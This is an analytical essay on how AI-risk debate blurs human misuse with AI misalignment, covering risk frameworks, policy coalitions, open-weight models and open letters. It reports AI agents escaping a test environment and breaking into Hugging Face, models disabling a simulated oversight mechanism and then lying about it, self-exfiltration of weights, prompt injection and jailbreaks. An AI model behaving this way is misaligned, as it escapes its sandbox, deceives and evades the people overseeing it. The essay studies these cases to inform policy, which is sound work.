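# How blurring human misuse and AI misalignment shapes the public debate on AI risk and its coalitions

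## Human misuse and AI acting on its own

Public debate about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) mixes the claim that people will use AI systems to do harm with the claim that AI systems will do harmful things nobody asked them to do. Researchers usually call the first danger *misuse* and the second *misalignment*. Both could lead to the same catastrophe, and speakers often switch between them without saying so. But different evidence bears on each, and in many cases different measures would help.

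In the clearest example of misuse, someone with no laboratory training wants to make a biological weapon, asks a chatbot how to grow a dangerous pathogen, and gets useful instructions. The intent to kill comes entirely from the person. According to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices do this.

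Misalignment can involve an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out many steps towards a goal with little supervision. For example, a company might give an agent a hacking exercise inside a sealed test environment, and the agent might find a way out and break into another firm's computers, though nobody told it to leave the test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, also without anyone at the company telling them to.

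Misuse is harm that a person or group brings about on purpose with the help of an AI system. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing goals or taking actions that its developers and users did not intend. If a user tricks a chatbot into giving forbidden advice, that is misuse, because the user intended the result even though the developers did not. Misuse and misalignment are different *mechanisms*, or ways that harm might come about. *Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. It might result from a misaligned system or from a person deliberately setting a system loose.

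In TechTarget's *AI existential risk*, Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, makes the same distinction between risks that come from AI itself and risks that come from people using it. An existential risk threatens human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Green thinks people are far more likely to use AI for existentially risky purposes than AI is to pursue such goals on its own, a claim that can be debated only if the two dangers are kept separate.

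### How laboratories and governments sort the risks

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, distinguishes four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches or surpasses people at nearly all mental work.) The areas differ in who, if anyone, intends harm. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment. A mistake has no adversary. For example, a system running a power grid overloads a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from competition, incentives or many interacting systems, with no single culprit.

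Shah and colleagues sort risks by intent because misuse and misalignment call for different defences. Against misuse, they want to keep bad actors away from dangerous capabilities by guarding the model against theft, training it to refuse harmful requests, vetting users and watching for suspicious activity. Against misalignment, they want better oversight during training so that the model does not acquire bad goals. In case it acquires them anyway, they want a second line of defence that treats the model as an untrusted insider.

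DeepMind's definition of misalignment covers much more than machines that rebel. It depends on the word "knowingly", which DeepMind interprets broadly. A system "knows" about a harm if the reason for the harm lies somewhere in the system or its training, even if the system could not put that reason into words. A model that rejects loan applicants because of their ethnicity is therefore misaligned, while one that tells a joke about death to a user, without knowing the user is at a funeral, has only made a mistake.

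Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment as harm against the *developer's* intent, so a company or government that builds a system in order to do harm seems to fall under neither. The philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) close this gap in *Misalignment or misuse?* by counting designers as well as users among the people who might misuse AI.

Bengio and colleagues, advised by nominees of more than 30 countries, sort AI risks into three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include loss of control as well as everyday errors such as invented facts and faulty code. They describe two main sources of misalignment. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want, or a system may draw the wrong lesson from sound training. In one experiment, an agent was trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When researchers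 moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compiles risks from existing frameworks. By March 2026 it contained 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. It classifies risks once by type of harm and once by cause. The classification by cause records separately whether a human or an AI system brings about the harm, whether it is intentional, and whether it comes before or after deployment. It can therefore include harm that a person causes through carelessness, which is neither misuse nor misalignment. The frameworks attribute 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to people. In another 21%, the cause is unclear or lies in the interaction between the two. These figures count entries in lists and don't measure how likely or severe the risks are.

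| | A person uses a model to make a weapon | An agent does what nobody asked | Harm without a single culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues (Google DeepMind) | Misuse | Misalignment, or a mistake | Structural risks |
| Bengio and colleagues (International AI Safety Report) | Malicious use | Malfunctions | Systemic risks, such as disruption of the labour market |
| Slattery and colleagues (MIT) | Malicious actors and misuse | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals | Competitive dynamics; multi-agent risks |

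The columns match only roughly, and the same term can mean different things in different documents. "Systemic risk" in the International AI Safety Report means the effects of AI spreading through society and the economy, while in the European Union's AI Act it means large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

None of these authors thinks human misuse and AI misalignment can always be cleanly separated. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out its own trained parameters. Bengio and colleagues describe attackers who hide instructions in a web page, so that an agent reading the page turns against its own user. To the user this looks like an agent going wrong, but a person planned it. Bengio and colleagues also point out that misuse could itself lead to loss of control, if someone directed an AI system to undermine human control out of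 malice or a belief that AI ought to be free.

Whether misuse counts as misalignment depends on whose intentions matter. Bengio and colleagues allow misalignment to mean conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society as a whole. If society's intentions are the standard, a chatbot that helps a poisoner as asked is misaligned, and misuse becomes a special case of misalignment. This section uses the narrower standard of developers' and users' intentions because it keeps the two separate.

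### A different quarrel: present harms and long-term risk

Many people know the AI debate through another division, between those worried about harms AI is already causing and those worried about a future catastrophe. This dispute intensified in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Other researchers objected that the letter focused on speculative risks and neglected existing ones.

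Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, describe the two camps as stereotypes, "Ethics" and "Alignment". The stereotypical Ethics member cares about bias, inequality and the treatment of workers, and sees their causes in society, while the Alignment member cares about extinction and sees a technical problem of specifying human aims in code. Bristow and colleagues think it is wrong to call these concerns "near-term" and "long-term", because discrimination will not go away soon and uncontrollable systems could do serious harm within a decade. They also list people who fit neither camp, including security professionals, open-source developers, regulators and enthusiasts for faster progress.

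That quarrel is mostly about which harms are real, when they occur, who suffers them and which deserve money and attention first. The distinction between misuse and misalignment is about cause, and each includes both present and future harms. Some misuse is happening now. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, which Bengio and colleagues cite, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Future misuse could include a small group using AGI to subjugate everyone else. Present cases of misalignment include the biased loan model and an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and hack them. The feared future case is a system that humanity cannot stop.

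People easily confuse the two divisions. The stereotype of Alignment ties extinction to runaway machines, so a listener who hears "existential risk" thinks of a runaway machine, even if the speaker meant an engineered plague. TechTarget attributes to "doomsayers" a single list of fears in which terrorists make cheap weapons and automated AI starts a nuclear war, and contrasts them with critics who would rather talk about bias and privacy. The article keeps the distinction between remote and present dangers but doesn't distinguish a terrorist from a malfunctioning machine until it gets to Green's comments.

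The two divisions overlap in one respect. Bristow and colleagues suspect that the root of the camps' disagreement is how likely AI agents are to escape human control. But someone who thinks such an escape is nearly impossible can, without contradiction, worry seriously about AI-assisted pathogens.

### Four forms of conflation

Conflation here means treating evidence, rebuttals or remedies that fit one mechanism as if they fit another. It isn't necessarily a mistake, and some researchers argue for dropping the distinction altogether. It takes four forms, each illustrated with an invented sentence.

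The simplest way to blur misuse and misalignment is to name an outcome without a mechanism, as in "Within ten years AI could kill millions of people." This statement may be true, and it doesn't itself confuse the two risks, but someone who fears terrorists and someone who fears runaway machines can both agree with it while picturing different events. Naming a field such as hacking doesn't remove the ambiguity, since a criminal could launch a cyberattack, but so could an AI agent that nobody told to.

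People can also mistake evidence of misuse for evidence of loss of control, as when they argue that the machines are slipping out of our control because criminals are already hacking companies with chatbots. A chatbot that helps a criminal is under the criminal's control. Bengio and colleagues hold that loss of control would require three things: systems capable enough to undermine human control, a propensity to use those capabilities that way, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. The criminals' success is evidence about capability, but it doesn't show whether the systems have that propensity.

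Some evidence does support both the misuse and the misalignment arguments. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. That result matters whether the next attacker is a person or a machine. Slattery and colleagues have a category for such cases, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", in which the harm may come from malicious people, misaligned systems or failure. Evidence about propensity, or what models tend to do, is harder to get and interpret. In one laboratory study, researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. The researchers had not asked for the sabotage, but their instruction makes the study weaker evidence of unprompted disobedience than a short summary would suggest.

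People also use rebuttals of one risk to dismiss the other. One such argument is that AI-made plagues are science fiction because a chatbot has no will of its own, but a human attacker can supply the intent. Others make the reverse mistake and use evidence about misuse to dismiss misalignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two studies from 2024 in which people planning a mock biological attack did not produce significantly more workable plans with a language model than with the internet alone. Those results were a fair answer to claims about weapons and the models of the day, although the companies' own tests a year later weakened it. The studies did not test whether AI agents ignore their instructions, so they don't answer worries about that.

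Finally, a speaker may present a remedy for one danger as a remedy for both, for example by promising that once AI does exactly what its owners want, neither terrorists nor rogue machines will threaten us. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that aligning AI in this way may instead increase the risk of misuse. A misaligned AGI might seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal. An AGI that reliably does what its operators want removes that danger but gives them a tool for dominating everyone else. Elaborate misuse even seems to require alignment, since nobody can carry out a long plan with an AGI that won't follow it.

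They find the same tension in current methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and their preferences guide its further training. Developers use the method to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to everyone, including attackers. Training for harmlessness counters misuse, but users regularly find prompts that get around it, and a small amount of further training can remove its effects. The problem is worst with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

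Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe this as a tradeoff that doesn't always hold. In principle, an AI system aligned with the interests of everyone it might affect, rather than only its owner's, would reduce both dangers. They also see promise in methods for controlling AI systems from outside and, above all, in good governance. Shah and colleagues, too, put monitoring and access limits on both of their lists. Some measures can therefore address both dangers, but advocates have to show that a given measure does so.

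### Four questions for every case

The same questions apply to an open letter, a Senate hearing, a state law, a hacking incident or a poll:

1. Which danger did people name? They may have meant misuse, misalignment, both, or an outcome with no mechanism attached.
2. What evidence did they offer, and does it bear on the danger they named?
3. What remedy did they ask for? A rule for *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, might demand tests for help with weapons, tests for disobedience, or both.
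4. Who joined the alliance, and who left it?

A *policy coalition* consists of people and groups who back the same measure, whether or not for the same reasons. A biosecurity expert and a researcher who fears runaway agents can sign the same vague statement and then disagree about a bill that deals only with weapons. Pollsters can use a *framing experiment* to measure whether the wording itself sways the wider public. They show randomly chosen groups different versions of a question and compare the answers.

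## Whether the distinction matters for policy

Some researchers would rather drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Richard Ngo argued for this in *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), a short talk that drew on research at OpenAI. Ngo observed that the other speakers disagreed on whether AI poses three kinds of risk or four, but that they all included misuse and misalignment.

Ngo doubts that threats should be sorted mainly by whether a human or an AI initiated them, because AI systems are changing from tools into agents. A person who misuses an agent gives the first instruction, and the agent does the rest. Events then look much the same as they would if the agent had thought of the plan itself.

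The technical defences overlap too. A company needs many of the same tools to monitor its models for disobedience as to monitor its users for crime. Researchers worried about misalignment look for models that behave well up to some point and then start behaving completely differently, while those worried about misuse look for backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker has planted in a model. Both groups are trying to find inputs that cause a radical change in a model's behaviour. Ngo draws a similar parallel between secret messages that AI systems might pass to each other and jailbreaks, the prompts people use to get around a model's safety training. Both are messages that could make a model do something bad.

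Ngo complains that "misuse" and "misalignment" each cover very different situations, depending on who is acting. He says armed forces probably build the worst bioweapons. A state will have AI for this purpose whether or not anyone publishes a model, so open release might mainly help the defenders. People usually focus instead on terrorists who download a free model, and conclude that nobody should release such models. Similarly, a misaligned system on a server in the Bahamas is a different problem from one with a million users, or one that a major military has adopted throughout.

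Ngo proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately. A terrorist group or a law-breaking corporation could be one. Either the humans or the AIs might be in charge, and it might not be clear which. Ngo thinks most technical and policy work can go ahead without knowing.

That seems right for monitoring, but several policies act on the first step, which Ngo sets aside. Identity checks, closed accounts and criminal trials all assume that a person gave the order. If nobody did, the fault lies in how a company trained or contained its system, and investigators have to look there. The definition also leaves out harm that involves no grab for power, such as a poisoning for revenge or the biased loan model that Google DeepMind counts as misaligned.

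Ngo also had a political motive, hoping that a frame covering fears of both small and large actors would keep the AI safety movement from splitting. People who fear small actors worry about AI spreading too widely, while people who fear large actors worry about a few holding too much of it. In Ngo's telling, Democrats lean towards the first fear and Republicans towards the second, and the movement could split along that line. Ngo offered this as a story, without polling to support it.

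Using one word for both misuse and misalignment doesn't guarantee a neutral frame. In *The New AI Policy Frontier*, Leicht describes the safety movement's early platform as a plan to control and align a small set of powerful systems under some government oversight. Its supporters used "misaligned" to describe both AI's propensity to escape human control and its susceptibility to criminal misuse. Because the plan assumed there would be a few central developers, it offered more to people who feared small actors than to people who feared the developers themselves.

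### Bob's business and the word "accident"

Some harms count as both misuse and misalignment. In *Misalignment and misuse* (2020), Katja Grace imagines a man called Bob deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy. His business will thrive with it, but he will struggle otherwise. He suspects that if everyone buys such systems, they will control everything within several hundred years. He buys it anyway, much as businesses buy petrol vehicles while believing that climate change will be a catastrophe. The systems eventually use all the resources in the universe to keep many 21st-century businesses nominally successful.

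The outcome looks like misalignment because the strange values that prevail belong to the AI systems. It also looks like misuse, since those values prevail only because people like Bob knowingly chose them. For the legislators who left the decision to Bob, it may have been an accident. Grace thinks this is a natural way for an economy to destroy the future, rather than an unusual edge case.

If misuse means harm caused on purpose, Bob isn't guilty of it, because he doesn't want the worthless future and only accepts it for the sake of a good business. A law against malicious users wouldn't cover him. Better alignment research would help only if the safer product were also the one he wanted to buy. Grace's comparison with petrol vehicles suggests treating the case like pollution, with taxes or limits that make buyers bear the costs they impose on others.

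The AI researcher David Krueger generalises the point in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), where "x-risk" means existential risk and "accident" includes misalignment. Krueger thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people will accept some risk to it for a large personal gain. Calling the result "misuse" suggests that a supervillain caused it, while "accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen it, which excuses developers who should have known better.

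Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe raised this objection before Krueger did, arguing in Lawfare in 2019 that AI's potentially destabilising effects on nuclear deterrence fit neither category. They wanted analysts to add a third, structural perspective, whereas Krueger asks people to stop using the two categories without caveats.

Several researchers disagreed in the replies to Krueger's post. Rohin Shah said that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, while "structural" sounds as though no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point but feared that talk of blame makes people think developers only need to be more careful, when competition will keep pushing them to be less careful. Steven Byrnes argued for keeping some such distinction because newcomers who hear that AI might kill everyone assume that somebody will order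 it to, even after he repeatedly explains that he means an AI whose makers didn't want that. Krueger replied that a side effect known in advance shouldn't be called an accident.

This is partly a disagreement about wording, and one commenter proposed "gross negligence" instead. It matters for policy because it is also about whether the remedy should target the developer or its incentives. A court can fine a careless company, but if every company cuts corners because its rivals do, the next one will be careless too.

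The labels can still be used for cases that involve both misuse and misalignment. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, lists catastrophic misuse, catastrophic misalignment and concentration of power as separate categories of disaster, but allows a scenario to belong to more than one.

### Why an obedient system can be more dangerous

The best reason to distinguish misuse from misalignment is that a measure that reduces one risk can increase the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make this argument about AGI capable enough to dominate humanity if it tries.

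Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung first defend the claim that a misaligned AGI would have reason to seek power. Critics object that moderate power may serve most goals as well as extreme power does, and that an AGI might run on a bundle of competing habits from its training rather than relentlessly pursue a single goal. The two reply that extreme power is useful for a goal without limits, such as maximising pleasure, even if it isn't for a limited one, such as having fun tonight. They add that any system worth calling an AGI could plan, and that even a system of habits might have learned to seek power. They consider the argument credible but don't claim to have established it.

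An AGI that does as it is told can be misused. The philosopher Simon Friederich argues that this follows from the definition of alignment, because a completely aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung test this claim by asking whose goals the system serves. If it serves only the management of one company, it ignores the interests of nearly all of humanity, and the managers can use it against everyone else without limit. But if it serves every being whose interests count morally, no such being is left to use it against, and Friederich's argument fails. The definition alone therefore can't show that alignment increases misuse.

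It also matters whether a system stays aligned when its operators' goals change. A *statically* aligned system shares their current goals but won't adopt new ones, while a *dynamically* aligned system adopts their new goals as well. Dynamic alignment is more useful to a would-be dictator, because long plans need revision along the way. Static alignment makes such plans harder, but it can turn into misalignment as soon as the operators want something new.

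The methods that laboratories use to align models can also be used to misalign them. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback; constitutional AI, in which a model supplies the feedback; and representation engineering, in which researchers alter a model's internal activity to make it, for example, more honest. The developers of constitutional AI acknowledged that the method could make it "easier to train pernicious systems". Anyone who can type a prompt can attempt a jailbreak, but representation engineering requires access to the model's internals, which only its designers have unless they publish the weights or someone steals them.

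The system to fear is one that follows instructions well enough to carry out a long plan but doesn't reliably refuse a harmful one. Commercial pressure favours such systems, since few customers want an assistant that resists them. Some safety work favours them too. Many researchers want AI to be *corrigible*, meaning that people can correct it after it has been built, but whoever gains control of a corrigible system can redirect it. An AGI with a fixed goal of resisting misuse would probably succeed most of the time, but people who fear an AI takeover worry about systems that protect their goals from change.

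Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter "necessarily speculative", and they examine only a few current techniques. They do not want to abandon alignment, which may be worth the added misuse risk. They ask that technical papers on alignment briefly assess how bad actors could use the method, and that safety tests cover misuse by designers and by people who steal the model, as well as by ordinary users. In *Safeguarding the safeguards* (2023), Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh advise governments to support specifically the alignment work that reduces accident or misuse risks, because alignment also has commercial value and some of it may have adverse effects.

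The conflict between reducing misuse and reducing misalignment is weaker for laws and institutions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect independent risk assessments, clear liability, customer checks and less racing between developers to reduce one danger without increasing the other. A legislator choosing among these measures needs the distinction less than a laboratory choosing a training method does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also think society has more influence over misuse, which depends on people's motives and opportunities, than over a sudden takeover by a system already strong enough to succeed.

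### Defences outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put the main defence against both misuse and misalignment in the same place. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI is more like electricity or the internet than a new species, and that people can keep control of it without drastic policies.

They think it is futile to rely on a model's own refusals to prevent misuse, because whether a request is harmful depends on facts the model doesn't have. A criminal who wants to trick a company's employees might ask a model to write a persuasive email, and a marketing department might ask for the same thing. Only the criminal's own software contains the rest of the plan, so a model that refuses will also block the marketers, and one that complies will also help the criminal. The useful defences come later in the attack: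 email filters, browser protections, secure operating systems and staff training. For bioweapons, they would screen purchases of the necessary materials.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same hardened systems to protect against misaligned AI. They also propose defences specific to misalignment, such as examining a model's internals for deception and testing it on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. For example, a robot that steals paperclips because someone asked for them "as quickly as possible" would be withdrawn from use long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth, until further measurements settled the question.

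The Hugging Face break-in counts partly against this view, because it happened during a test, when Narayanan and Kapoor expect bad behaviour to be found before it does much harm. It also supports their advice, because better-protected computers would have helped whether the intruder was an agent or a person.

The policies discussed so far don't require a choice between the two dangers, but policies about who may have powerful AI do. If the danger is an uncontrollable superintelligence, it makes sense to let only a few closely watched organisations build it. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach *nonproliferation*, and it includes export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models. If the danger is people using AI for their own ends, they prefer *resilience*, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and often making powerful AI more widely available to defenders. Nonproliferation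 concentrates power and leaves everyone dependent on a few models with the same weaknesses, but spreading AI widely could make a superintelligence impossible to contain.

They doubt that a compromise between the two would work. They would begin with measures that help in either case, such as whistleblower protections, incident reporting and research on how attackers really use AI. They would then cautiously promote competition and open models, ready to reverse course. Someone who thinks we would get no second chance with a superintelligence has little reason to accept that last step.

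### Whether people are the real danger

In popular debate, the rejection of misalignment often takes a simpler form: people are the danger, so there is no need to worry about machines taking over. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected versions of this from the media and rebuilt them as the Argument from Human Frailty. One of the team works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but the reconstruction is fair and easy to check:

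1. AI can pose an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. If so, reducing the relevant frailties can minimise or mitigate the risk.
3. Therefore, reducing those frailties can minimise or mitigate it.
4. There are good reasons to reduce them anyway.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, scenarios of AI takeover need few resources of their own.

The conclusion is that they need few. "Frailty" here covers ignorance, bias, selfishness and recklessness in both individuals and groups, and it can affect how AI is designed, used or regulated.

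The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but two of them are weak. Swoboda and colleagues challenge premise 1 by imagining researchers who work separately and each act sensibly, but whose results become dangerous in combination. A defender can answer that failing to coordinate is itself a frailty. But then every technological disaster counts as human frailty if traced back far enough, and the premise is no longer specific to AI.

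Premise 5 doesn't follow from the fact that frailty is worth reducing, because someone has to study takeovers to know which frailties could lead to one. The definition of frailty also includes a design frailty that is the failure to align a system with human values. Removing that frailty would require alignment research, which is largely what the argument was meant to show we could neglect.

Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that people can overcome their limitations enough, or that they would get a second chance if they failed with a superintelligence. They accept that many serious AI risks would shrink if people behaved better. That is a good argument for regulating people, but it doesn't settle how much to spend on studying AI systems.

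### Seven measures compared

The practical test is to compare how particular measures affect misuse and misalignment. The table also notes where a measure may help with one and worsen the other. For export controls, it draws on *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), which points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

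| Measure | Against misuse | Against misalignment | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | Strong. A thief with the weights can retrain the model as its designers could | Helps if a system tries to smuggle out its own weights, but doesn't change its goals | Leaves power with the company or state that holds the weights |
| User screening | Strong for models on a company's servers, useless for downloaded ones | Weak when no user asked for the harm | Little between the two dangers, though it can cost legitimate users their privacy |
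| Pre-release testing | Needs tests of dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons | Needs tests of what a model tends to do, such as deceiving its overseers | A pass on one kind of test can create false confidence about the other |
| Liability | Gives companies a reason to block abuse | Gives them a reason to prevent malfunctions, but comes too late for an irreversible takeover | Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect none. Causes may be hard to prove |
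| Export controls | Can slow hostile states and groups. Khawam thinks they work only at the right chokepoints | May leave fewer developers to supervise | Narayanan and Kapoor expect concentrated power and shared weaknesses |
| Pause in training | Delays new abilities but doesn't recall existing models | Gives researchers and regulators time | Defenders also go without better tools, and a state that ignores the pause may gain an advantage |
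| Alignment research | Training models to refuse deters casual offenders, but better obedience helps determined ones | Strong, if it works | The clearest conflict of the seven |

Most of the conflicts concern power. Securing model weights and restricting exports protect against outsiders but strengthen insiders, which makes sense only to someone who trusts the insiders. The label "misuse" obscures this because it covers both terrorists who use AI and governments that turn their own AI on their citizens.

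### Open-weight models and three feared actors

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can screen questions about hacking or biological weapons and shut down suspicious accounts. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, notes that a downloaded model has no such filters and that nobody can revoke access to it. But businesses and researchers can run open models on their own machines, adapt them and usually pay less.

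This question helped divide the two sides over California's SB 1047 in 2024, and by 2026 it was also about China. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) notes that most of the capable open models are Chinese. He cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

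If the feared actor is a terrorist or criminal, releasing a model's weights matters a great deal, because it removes every safeguard that depends on the company seeing what its users do. The obvious rule is to test models for dangerous abilities and withhold the weights of those that have them. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, published a report arguing that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it.

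This answer appeals to security officials and is convenient for companies that sell closed models, so its supporters face suspicion about their motives. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that some people accused the company of wanting a ban on open models to protect its business. He replies that Anthropic has never advocated one, and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

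Withholding weights also has limits. If open models are only months behind, a company that withholds its weights delays misuse by only months unless its competitors do the same. Someone planning a biological attack still needs laboratory skills and equipment, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor would rather restrict dangerous materials. They also warn that software defenders need capable models to find flaws before attackers do.

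A state with its own AI laboratories doesn't need anyone else's weights. Ngo concludes that openness may be an advantage in this case, since it helps the state's potential victims defend themselves. Amodei accepts the premise but doesn't draw that conclusion. He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He considers it "irrelevant" to that danger whether the government publishes its models or whether American businesses use them. To him, this is an argument against the ban on Chinese open models that some US officials were reportedly considering in July 2026, because the ban wouldn't affect the military competition.

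For people who live under such a government, openness can matter more. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, describes a dissident planning a protest. If she asks a chatbot on a company's servers, the authorities may be able to get her questions from the company, which they can't do if she runs a model on her own laptop. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone can't yet run the personal agents activists need. The same privacy protects terrorists equally well, so the case for openness depends on whether one expects dissidents or terrorists to gain more from it.

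Fear of powerful states and companies brings together allies who otherwise have little in common. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, whom *Media Monitor* cites, considers preventing mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. Gladstein and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, both support open models. Huang promoted a letter supporting open weights that more than 150 companies signed, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM. People who want to compete with China support open models for another reason. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority so that it doesn't cede the field to China. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for American open models.

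China's position is less settled than its rivals tend to assume. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping used a July speech to call both for openness and for AI to remain secure and controllable. The American camps also do not match the party split that Ngo feared. Under a Republican president, some officials considered restricting open models from China, while a conservative think tank wanted to encourage open models in the United States.

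If the danger is a misaligned system, publishing the weights makes mistakes harder to undo, because a company can withdraw a faulty model from its own servers but can't recall downloaded copies. This puts people who fear runaway AI on the same side as those who fear terrorists in opposing release. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that open models also help independent researchers with little money study alignment, so some people who fear misalignment will want weights to be public, at least while the models are too weak to escape human control.

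Keeping a misaligned model private doesn't make it safe, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. People who mainly fear misalignment therefore have reason to demand oversight of training and internal use, which a rule about publishing weights doesn't provide.

The alliance against open release would find it harder to stay united if developers learned to permanently remove dangerous knowledge from a model. A biosecurity expert might then accept the release of a model without knowledge of pathogens, while someone who feared that the model would pursue its own goals would still object.

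## Open letters from 2023 to 2026 and who signed them

People who want different AI policies can often still sign the same letter, and four letters published between 2023 and 2026 attracted wide attention this way. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which attacked one company, Anthropic.

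| Letter | Published | Signatures | Danger in the text | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | March 2023 | 31,810 | Propaganda, lost jobs, minds that replace people, loss of control | At least six months without training models more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Extinction statement | May 2023 | Hundreds in the first week | Extinction, with no mechanism | That the risk become a global priority |
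| Superintelligence statement | October 2025 | 134,015 on the organisers' list | A long list in the preamble, none in the statement itself | A prohibition until two conditions are met |
| Statement on Anthropic | November 2026 | More than 1,000 in the first week | AI that concentrates power and escapes human control | That people reject the company's attempt to amass power |

### The pause letter

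The pause letter contains four rhetorical questions. Should we let machines fill our information channels with propaganda? Should we automate every job, even the fulfilling ones? Should we develop minds that might replace us? Should we risk losing control of our civilisation? The first describes machines spreading propaganda, but propaganda is usually misuse, since somebody wants people to believe it. The second is about mass unemployment, which would be a structural harm. The last two are about AI that people can't control. The letter doesn't mention terrorists or weapons.

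The letter's main request best fits a concern about loss of control. Laboratories were to publicly and verifiably stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. This would have done little about propaganda, because GPT-4 could already write it. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) confirms that the pause wouldn't affect systems already on the market. The letter's remedies for misuse come later, in a list of things for governments to develop. Watermarks, for example, would help people tell real material from synthetic material and trace leaked models.

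The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" cited work from both sides of the dispute over present harms and long-term risk. Its references include a report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. All four publicly rejected the letter within days. They argued that the harm comes from people and companies deploying AI systems now, and that talk of powerful digital minds draws attention away from those people and companies.

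The Future of Life Institute advertised early signers including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Elon Musk signed too. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, from Bengio's institute Mila, emphasised AI that can rival human intelligence and a race that nobody controls. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, signed for nearly the opposite reason. He wrote that week that his immediate worry was unreliable systems in wide use and the criminals and terrorists who might exploit them, not superintelligent machines.

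A signature was a poor guide to what someone feared. Marcus signed without sharing the fear of runaway AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about it for two decades and feared it more than almost anyone, refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too short. The organisers warned that their explanations did not necessarily reflect the signers' views.

### One sentence about extinction

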